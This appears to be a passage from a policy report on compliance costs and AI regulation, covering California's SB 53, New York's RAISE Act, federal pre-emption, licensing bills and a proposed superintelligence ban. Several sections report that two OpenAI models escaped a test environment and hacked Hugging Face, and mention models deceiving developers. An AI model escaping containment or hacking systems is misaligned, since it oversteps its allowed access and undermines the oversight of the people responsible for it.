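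### Whether AI will do the compliance work

If AI could do most compliance work, institutions with compliance departments might lose their advantage. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, written jointly by a supporter and a sceptic of stricter AI rules, makes the best case for this. AI agents could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in a model, write the required reports, track changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. Some frontier developers already use AI to search their models for flaws.

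Other costs would remain. AI agents can't guard a data centre, and some tests need human experts, such as tests of whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen. If a rule requires a six-month wait before release, better software won't shorten it.

The paper proposes that some rules should take effect only once a regulator finds that software can handle most of the compliance. In its example, the software would have to determine whether a law covers a given model, with error rates of at most 1% and at a cost of at most $10,000 per model. That price would be about 0.5% of the €2 million project's budget, whereas The Future Society's internal and outside tests would take 23%. A price cap like this turns a large fixed cost into a small charge per model, the change small institutions need most. The paper acknowledges the danger that the risk will arrive before the software does.

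Automation without a price cap would help small institutions, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce large developers' relative advantage. If it cut all the costs The Future Society estimated by 80%, the university project's burden would fall from 41% of its budget to about 8%, which might well save the project. But the burden on a 10²⁶ FLOP model would fall by the same proportion, from 0.07% to 0.014%. Regulators might also require more documents once they become cheaper to produce.

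Large developers may also benefit sooner, since they can use their newest models before anyone else. If only a few companies sell approved compliance software, they could charge high prices, and the paper suggests that regulators wait until several companies sell it. Governments can also supply the tools themselves. The Commission plans to do this on a small scale for one of the high-risk duties, assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights, by turning its template into a standalone automated tool on its website.

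The training data summaries also suggest that software can lower the cost of writing a disclosure but cannot reduce the harm a company may suffer from what it reveals. The companies with the world's most capable AI have published some of the vaguest summaries, although they could have had a model draft better ones within hours.

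## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California and New York, like the EU, mostly require AI developers to publish documents, but their laws cover far fewer organisations. They apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 16 times the compute used to train the larger Apertus model. Both laws grew out of a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which critics said would cripple academic AI research.

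### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

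Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed their report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, with amendments that brought it close to the California law. The table draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and on Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
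|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Before training | Published framework | Published framework |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional | Optional |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Report on each new model | n/a | Published at release | Published at release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
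| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53 and RAISE, the deadline is 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life or could cause serious injury.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. RAISE lost its audit requirement too, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

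### The dispute over academic and open-weight research

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the best-known academic case against SB 1047 in a *Fortune* article in August 2024. She argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, so companies might stop releasing open-weight models. She thought this would leave students and academics, who already had far less data and computing power than big companies, without good models to study. She argued that the shutdown requirement would make this worse, because few people would build on a model that its developer might switch off. Li had recently founded an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

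Li worried that academics would lose access to the models they use, not that they would have to comply as developers. No exemption for small developers would prevent that loss.

Supporters replied that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so start-ups and university groups could carry on as before. Wiener amended the bill so that its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would become responsible for the new version in place of the original developer. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill.

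The amendments addressed the fear that a developer would switch off a downloaded model, but they didn't fully address the concern about future releases. A company can't take back weights it has published, so a developer that had to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse might have kept its best models closed. Any such loss would have come with later models, because no open-weight model of the time was large enough to be covered. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the leading ones, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training.

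Newsom chose Li as one of the three leaders of the expert group, and SB 53 avoids the provisions Li had objected to. A developer that releases an open-weight model has to publish the same documents as one that keeps its model closed, but doesn't have to control what happens to copies of the model. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the University of California among the bill's supporters, along with several organisations that do independent safety research, including Redwood Research and Apart Research. Crowding out would hurt these organisations, so their support is some evidence, though not proof, that the law is harmless to them.

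### Two tiers of developer

Both laws put developers that pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a first tier with light duties. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. California also forbids them to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

The heavier duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. In their report on each new model, they must summarise the risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. In California they must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The $1 million penalty applies only to this second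 tier.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. California has no such clause, and its revenue threshold might not help a university much. The threshold is based on gross revenue, and a large university can take in well over $500 million from tuition, grants and hospitals while its AI researchers have a tiny fraction of that. A university that passed 10²⁶ FLOP could end up in the heavier tier, while a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would be in the lighter one. New York's exemption doesn't mention independent research institutes, so a non-profit developer would have to rely on the thresholds in both states.

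Academics who fine-tune a frontier model don't become frontier developers in California. The definition covers only someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a university that adapts an existing model doesn't have to count the original developer's computation.

### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast and would need about 31 million hours, or $124 million at an assumed $4 an hour. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as quickly, could cut the cost to $60–70 million.

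These figures cover one successful training run. They leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which helps explain why Wiener's office said companies covered by SB 53 were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training.

The table shows how long various groups of chips would take to reach the threshold, treating each chip as an H100 running at 40% of its top speed.

| Chips | Number | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
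|---|---|---|
| Typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey | 4 | 2,000 years |
| Princeton University's 2024 AI cluster | 300 | 27 years |
| Most chips used at once for Apertus | 4,096 | Almost 2 years |
| OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate | 1.7 million | 41 hours |

OpenAI wouldn't use all its chips for one training run, and few academics could keep even four chips running continuously. Still, a university is unlikely to cross the laws' compute threshold by accident. The $140 million is more than nine times the median annual spending on computing research in Allen and Taufer's better-funded group of states. A national supercomputing centre could cross the threshold by giving most of its machine to one model for months, but that would be a deliberate decision, and the centre would have plenty of time to check the law.

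New York exempts universities from a rule that none of them is close to triggering. California has no such exemption, but this currently adds nothing to their compliance costs.

### Which companies wanted these laws

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, contrary to what Stigler's argument that incumbents usually want regulation would predict. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the much newer developer xAI, supported it. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls it unusual that eight members of Congress from California also intervened in the debate.

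The opposition makes economic sense. SB 1047 exempted small developers, so it couldn't help the largest companies by raising their small rivals' costs. Its penalties also rose with the cost of training, so the companies with the largest models could have faced the largest penalties.

Anthropic supported SB 53 as well. OpenAI lobbied against it, and trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted it changed. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued that small companies shouldn't face burdens designed for large ones: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This describes fixed costs fairly, but it is a poor argument against SB 53, which exempts nearly all early-stage teams. In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic both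 welcomed the final version of RAISE, but a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president set out to defeat Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it.

OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law.

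This fits Stigler's theory better. OpenAI had already begun paying for safeguards of this kind, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring them would cost it little extra, while rivals without them would have to add them. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could protect established developers from newcomers if they eventually applied to more companies. At the current thresholds, though, most of the rivals that would have to spend more are other large companies. OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair, and may simply have learned from the incident that the rules were too weak. Kimura thought the extra safeguards might be needed even if they helped OpenAI.

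The record offers little evidence that incumbents designed these laws to keep others out. Incumbents spent two years trying to stop or weaken the laws. They succeeded, but this mostly reduced their own costs, because small developers were already exempt.

### How a threshold ages

A threshold set in FLOP becomes less accurate over time, partly because cheaper computing lets more organisations cross it, as with the EU's thresholds. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a $140 million training run would cost $35 million after five years and about $9 million after ten. A consortium of universities could pay for that, and California's lack of a research exemption would then start to matter.

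Developers also learn to get more capability from each operation. DeepSeek's V3, which rivalled leading US models on many tests when it came out in late 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. Carnegie Endowment reports that critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold might come to cover routine models while missing smaller, dangerous ones. The revenue threshold can also miss dangerous models, since a company can have one long before it has many customers.

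California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change them. New York gives its regulator more power to write detailed rules. Updating a threshold quickly keeps it covering the right models, but it also means a developer planning a training run two years ahead can rely less on the protection. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make.

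Politicians can also reduce the protection deliberately. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. If "all" included small developers, the testing would be a large fixed cost for organisations that SB 53 does not cover. These are recommendations, and a bill could still keep the thresholds.

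Another problem with any threshold is that people may stay below it on purpose. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, which looks at France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and meet other obligations. France has an unusually large number of firms with just under 50 employees.

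The share of firms that innovate, measured by patents, drops sharply just below the threshold. That alone doesn't prove much, because firms of different sizes differ in many ways. Stronger evidence comes from how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports grew for reasons outside their control. Most innovated more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because growing would have meant more regulation.

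Aghion and colleagues used a model fitted to these data to estimate that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduce total innovation in the economy by 5.7%. Most of this loss comes from firms that innovate less once they reach a certain size, and only a small part from a shift towards smaller firms. The rules reduced only incremental patents, because a firm with a radical idea would expect to grow far past 50 employees, so the threshold gave it no reason to hold back.

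The last finding matters most for AI. A company training a frontier model is making a radical bet and hopes to go well beyond $500 million in revenue, so it seems unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. For a company that earned $50 million on sales of $500 million, a compliance cost of $1 million a year would be 2% of profits, close to the French burden. But most of that cost is fixed, so its share of profits would fall as the company grew, whereas a works council's minimum budget grows with the payroll.

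Staying below the compute threshold is easier, because a developer chooses how long to train. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and probably lose very little performance. Under SB 53, a small company has hardly any reason to do this, since the first tier requires only a web page for each model and a report if something goes badly wrong. It would have a much stronger reason if an audit or licence were required at the same threshold.

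### Cost estimates and the public computing cluster

California's official analysis of SB 53 estimates the state's costs but not developers' costs. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. The bill's sponsors said its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. That is plausible for companies that already published safety frameworks, but the sponsors wanted the bill to pass. The Future Society's figure for a model of this size, €1.4 million or 0.07% of investment, is probably too high for SB 53 because it includes compulsory outside tests.

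New York also charges large developers for the cost of running its programme. If that cost were $2 million a year as well, and five companies split it equally, each would pay $400,000, which is 0.08% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

SB 53 could benefit academics more than it costs them, through a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law creates a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, with four members representing universities, research institutions and national laboratories. The state would own the cluster and employ people to help researchers use it, and the University of California would host it if possible. Even a few thousand chips would meaningfully expand what academics could study.

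So far CalCompute is only a plan. The consortium's report on the cluster's design and funding is due by 1 January 2027 (National Law Review 2026, *California’s SB 53*). The state estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, and said the University of California's cost of running the cluster was unknown but potentially significant. The university may accept private donations towards it. New York was already setting up a similar cluster when SB 53 passed.

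### The first year of SB 53

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). The accusation depended on OpenAI having published a framework that it was legally required to follow. Outsiders can use such documents for research without a company's permission and without paying for access, although developers may remove trade secrets and security details.

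State officials said the Hugging Face hack in July didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. Under the law, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. Cases where a model deceives its developer can be reportable even without harm, but not if the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. KQED points out that nobody knows how many similar escapes other companies have not disclosed. OpenAI disclosed this one voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own within days.

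Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident to meet opponents' concerns. A broader definition would have added little work for a large developer, perhaps a few more reports a year, and could have given the state and independent researchers early evidence of a serious problem.

The hack revived ideas from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, including parts of the bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order led to the November recommendations. California also passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

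Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large frontier developers to have independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Mandatory audits create more demand for third-party evaluators than disclosure rules do, because a company can write a few dozen pages of disclosure mostly by itself. This demand may extend beyond Illinois if, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects, many developers follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

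There is no sign yet that SB 53 has made anyone stop training frontier models or moved research between institutions. One year is too short to see much effect, and the law covers so few developers that a single departure would be hard to interpret.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt these laws, either by replacing them with a national law or by forbidding states to have them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws.

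In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft House bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft that would also override state laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

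The usual argument for pre-emption is that fifty sets of rules would mean fifty fixed costs, which small companies could least afford. Such duplication was a serious problem under the Clinical Trials Directive, which required sponsors to apply separately in every country. The argument is weaker against the frontier AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and a developer can publish one framework for all three. The main extra costs are New York's shorter deadline and registration fee and the Illinois audit, and only developers with more than $500 million in revenue pay for the registration and audit.

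Pre-emption would save small developers very little, because they have almost no duties under these laws. A federal power to block releases could cost them far more than all three state laws combined if it applied below the states' thresholds.

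## Licences, premarket approval and bans for advanced AI

The EU's, California's and New York's rules don't require anyone to get government permission before training or releasing an AI model. Several American proposals would require a licence or a test before release, or ban some models altogether. Supporters of an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, also want to restrict some research. None of these proposals is in force, so the following account of their effects is based on their terms and on comparisons with older permission systems, such as drug approval.

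### From licences to compulsory testing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. At the same hearing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline under which companies developing advanced general-purpose models would register with an independent body, test their models and report incidents. The outline gave GPT-4 as an example of a covered model and set no compute threshold. A licensing requirement tied to GPT-4's capabilities would soon have applied to smaller developers. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's V3 was better than the original GPT-4, although its training compute was far below California's threshold.

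The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a bill in 2024 that would have required permits for the most dangerous systems. Congress passed neither proposal.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill they introduced in the Senate that September. It would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asked. Anyone who released a model without taking part, or refused to take part before release, would pay at least $1 million a day.

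This is weaker than drug approval because the bill sets no pass mark. A developer could join the programme, get an alarming report and release the model anyway. The bill also does not specify how long testing may take or whether a developer has to wait for the results. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers and no new money. The post still describes the programme as a de facto regulatory scheme and predicts that it will become an active one. That seems likely, since the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days.

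The bill has no exemption for universities or safety research. Universities don't train models of this size, but the bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" one for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and it doesn't define "substantially". A research group that adapts an open-weight model trained above the threshold and posts its version online might therefore be a frontier developer under the Senate bill, though it isn't one under California's law. About six days of the minimum fine would use up the median annual computing research budget in Allen and Taufer's lower-funded states.

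Joining the programme might be only a small burden for such a group, because the government would do the testing and a group whose weights are already public has few secrets to hand over. A company that relies on keeping its weights secret has more to lose if they leak.

The programme could also create work for outside evaluators, because it provides for independent third-party assessments where feasible. But these would be classified, so an academic group with foreign students might not get the clearances it needed, and couldn't publish what it found.

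LegisLetter's page on S. 2938 lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to stop some AI development altogether. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

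The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan before building an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Systems with certain "precursor" traits would be banned. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

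The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for universities or safety research, and the prohibition applies to any "person or entity". But Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so presumably much academic work on small models could continue.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Some people who want stricter regulation did not endorse it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus supported an AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, but opposed a permanent ban by one country.

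The bill has not become law and will lapse in January along with the 2025 one. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and considers it a priority for the next Congress.

### Whether the precursor traits cover today's models

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Sanders's bill would outlaw models that companies already use. The bill defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, including a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to change its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Using it only inside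 a company would count as deployment.

Reason's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another of the six traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

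The argument is convincing for hacking, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face two months before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. It is less certain for research, because a court could decide that a model that writes code and runs experiments for human researchers doesn't automate "the process" of research. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" it, and a system needs only one trait to be covered. Even the definition of superintelligence could cover the best current models, since it requires only that they match people across a broad range of tasks.

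This may not be a mistake, because a bill meant to stop the leading companies from going further has to apply to something they are doing now. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could keep modified versions of some existing models.

The word "possess" causes more trouble for researchers outside those companies. A company can modify the model on its own servers, but thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model, and any of them could be breaking the law if the model has one of the traits. Some safety researchers deliberately train models to deceive so that they can test ways of detecting deception, and without an exemption the ban could cover these experiments. Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A university's lawyers would probably tell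 researchers to avoid doubtful cases.

### Limits on research itself

The bills of 2025 and 2026 regulate AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also want to stop research that would make superintelligence easier to build. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, points out that a single 2017 paper described an algorithm that made it practical to train language models on specialised commercial chips. It argues that if another discovery allowed powerful AI to run on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would have to monitor far more people, with harsher measures that would fail sooner. By this reasoning, research into more efficient algorithms is dangerous even if the researcher never trains a large model.

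The book proposes an international ban and suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey has four GPUs and would be under that limit, but Princeton's 300-chip cluster would exceed it. Larger clusters could still operate under monitoring, but a treaty would probably also limit the size of training runs. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would have prohibited training the larger Apertus model.

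For academics, the restriction on algorithms would matter more than any limit on chips. Universities can contribute a great deal to research on doing more with less computing, because it suits people who have little of it. Most AI rules can spare small institutions by exempting small projects, but that wouldn't work here because a small project could produce the discovery the treaty is meant to prevent. Academics would lose access to a research subject, and no amount of funding could make up for that.

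Safety research would be partly affected too. A cheaper way to retrain a model could help academics study how models learn to deceive, but could also help someone build a dangerous model. A treaty body would have to decide which papers are acceptable. The select agent rules control physical samples, but researchers can carry an idea for an algorithm in their heads, so enforcement would probably rely on controlling funding, publication and employment.

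No government has adopted such a treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The table compares the four main approaches.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What it would restrict | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
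| Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing outline (2023) | Advanced general-purpose models | Development without registering | None stated, but aimed at companies |
| Senate testing bill (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Development and release without joining the programme | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Superintelligence, a precursor trait, or advanced AI | Development, possession, funding and use; release of advanced AI without approval | None in the sponsors' summary |
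| Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal (2025) | Large groups of chips; research on more efficient algorithms | Unmonitored computing and some research | Some research is itself the target |

### What a six-month wait would cost

The burden of any approval system depends heavily on how long approval takes. In a hypothetical example, two companies each finish training a model and then wait six months for permission to release it. Each spends $20 million a month on staff and rented chips for the project, so each spends $120 million while it waits.

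The first company earns $6 billion a year from its older models, so it takes in $3 billion during the wait, and the $120 million is 4% of that. It can also move people and chips to its next model. If two thirds of the $120 million goes to useful work there, the company wastes only $40 million, or 1.3% of its revenue for the period.

The second company is new and has no revenue. It has $200 million of its investors' money left, enough for ten months. After a six-month review it has $80 million, which gives it four months to find customers or more investors. If the review takes ten months, the money runs out just as the approval arrives. The company could protect itself by raising another $120 million before the review, but if investors valued it at $600 million before adding their money, its existing owners would give up a sixth of the company.

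The established company could still lose more in dollars. If its new model would have added $50 million a month to its profits, a six-month delay would cost it another $300 million. It might lobby hard against an approval system that would hurt its new rival far more, so its opposition wouldn't be good evidence about who would gain.

AI models also go out of date quickly. Under Rogers's formula for medical devices, a six-month delay reduces the value of a product by about 11% if its profit falls by a fifth each year. If its profit halves each year, the loss is 29%. These figures overstate the loss if every developer has to wait, because the better models that would have replaced this one are delayed too. The newcomer still has to pay its staff during the delay, even if its competitors are also waiting.

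Asking for permission before training helps a small company because it learns of a refusal before paying for the training run. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a plan before training and approval before release. But a regulator can't learn everything about how the finished model will behave from a plan, so the company would still risk being refused at the second review, after it had paid for training.

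A legal deadline for approval decisions would help newcomers most, because they could raise the right amount of money in advance. Automatic approval after the deadline, as under the 1938 drug law, would go further, but it would be hard to defend for a model that might cause a catastrophe, since an understaffed agency could accidentally approve the model by missing the deadline.

### How permission could entrench the leading companies

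An approval system would let the state control whether rivals can enter the market, which is what Stigler thought powerful industries wanted most. Many critics were suspicious for this reason when Altman asked for licences in 2023, although OpenAI later opposed California's much milder SB 1047.

Licensing could favour established AI developers even if nobody intended it. Drug approval favoured large companies, partly because FDA reviewers were quicker with companies they knew. In AI, that familiarity could build up quickly. A developer that released a model every two months would have made six applications after a year, while a new company might be making its first. In Carpenter and colleagues' drug data, having made six applications was associated with approval about three months sooner.

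The first medical device of each type takes longer to approve than later ones. A similar delay could recur with almost every new generation of AI models, because nobody would yet know what evidence the regulator wanted. Large developers have staff who can help write the standards, which may then suit the way those developers already work.

Independent safety researchers could lose out even if they never apply for a licence or approval themselves. The Senate bill counts releasing an open-weight model as deployment, and a regulator that could refuse approval would have good reason to be strictest with such releases. Outside researchers would then have fewer capable models to examine, as Li feared would happen under SB 1047, and a larger share of safety research would happen inside the companies whose models need checking. Government testing could replace some of the lost outside research, but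 classified results don't help other researchers find mistakes in the tests.

Some work might also move abroad. A participant in the discussion of *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, which is about the Center for AI Policy's draft, drew an analogy with gain-of-function research, where people can do risky virus experiments in another country if the United States bans them. A wealthy government could offer to supply the data centres that frontier developers need.

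### When the loss might be acceptable

The simplest reply is that very few organisations would need permission. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of companies building frontier systems in the United States at five to ten. If computing costs already keep everyone else out, an approval rule at the frontier takes few real opportunities away from small companies. This is a good answer for universities but a weaker one for well-funded start-ups, which are the organisations most likely to become the next frontier developers.

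Which developers are covered also depends on the threshold. The 2025 bill sets a high one, which the energy secretary couldn't change without a joint resolution of Congress. The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill describe abilities, so smaller developers would come under the ban as those abilities got cheaper to produce.

A second reply is that concentration is useful because it leaves regulators with fewer developers to oversee. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, which would be more than three per developer if there were ten frontier developers, but about one for every three if there were a hundred. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that covering too many organisations would distract regulators who are already short of technical expertise. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about consumer hardware goes further, implying that governments can prevent dangerous AI only while few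 people can build it.

Concentrating AI development in a few companies probably makes it easier for a regulator to know what developers are doing. But a handful of very rich companies can also put more pressure on the regulator, which probably makes it harder to stop them. The regulator also has fewer developers to compare when it judges whether a safety measure is practical. If one of these companies makes a serious mistake, more of the world is likely to be using its model.

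Supporters of a ban reply, above all, that preventing a catastrophe would be worth some loss of competition. Suppose an approval system cost society $50 billion a year in lost competition and delayed products, and that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The system would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. These numbers are also invented, and people disagree about the real ones far too much for any estimate of compliance costs to settle the question. One Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders–Casar bill thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of current AI development, and someone with that view would consider a less competitive industry a minor problem.

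The reply works only if the system reduces the risk. A developer can fail the 2025 bill's tests and release its model anyway, so the bill would prevent a disaster only if the results changed what developers or Congress did next. A regulator with the power to refuse approval could block a dangerous model directly, but only if its tests found the danger. If outside researchers are good at finding such dangers, shutting them out would reduce safety as well as competition, so research access could be worth protecting even under a very strict law.

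An outright ban also hurts different developers than a licence does. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the leading companies would lose most at first because they have the models with the most dangerous abilities, while smaller developers whose models had none of the listed traits might catch up. The leaders could regain their advantage once the pause ended and the department began approving models, since they would have the money to survive the pause and the staff to apply first.

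### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should decide whom to regulate based on characteristics of the company rather than of any particular model. The rules might apply when a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing, exceeds a set amount. Financial and insurance regulation already works this way, because risky products in those industries change faster than the rules.

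Their main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, released shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It performed much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering and gave it more computing power to do so. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count that extra computing power. The smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models on these tasks and would almost certainly have been exempt from SB 1047.

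Measuring training compute is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. States could answer differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs, which would cost them and developers money without making anyone safer.

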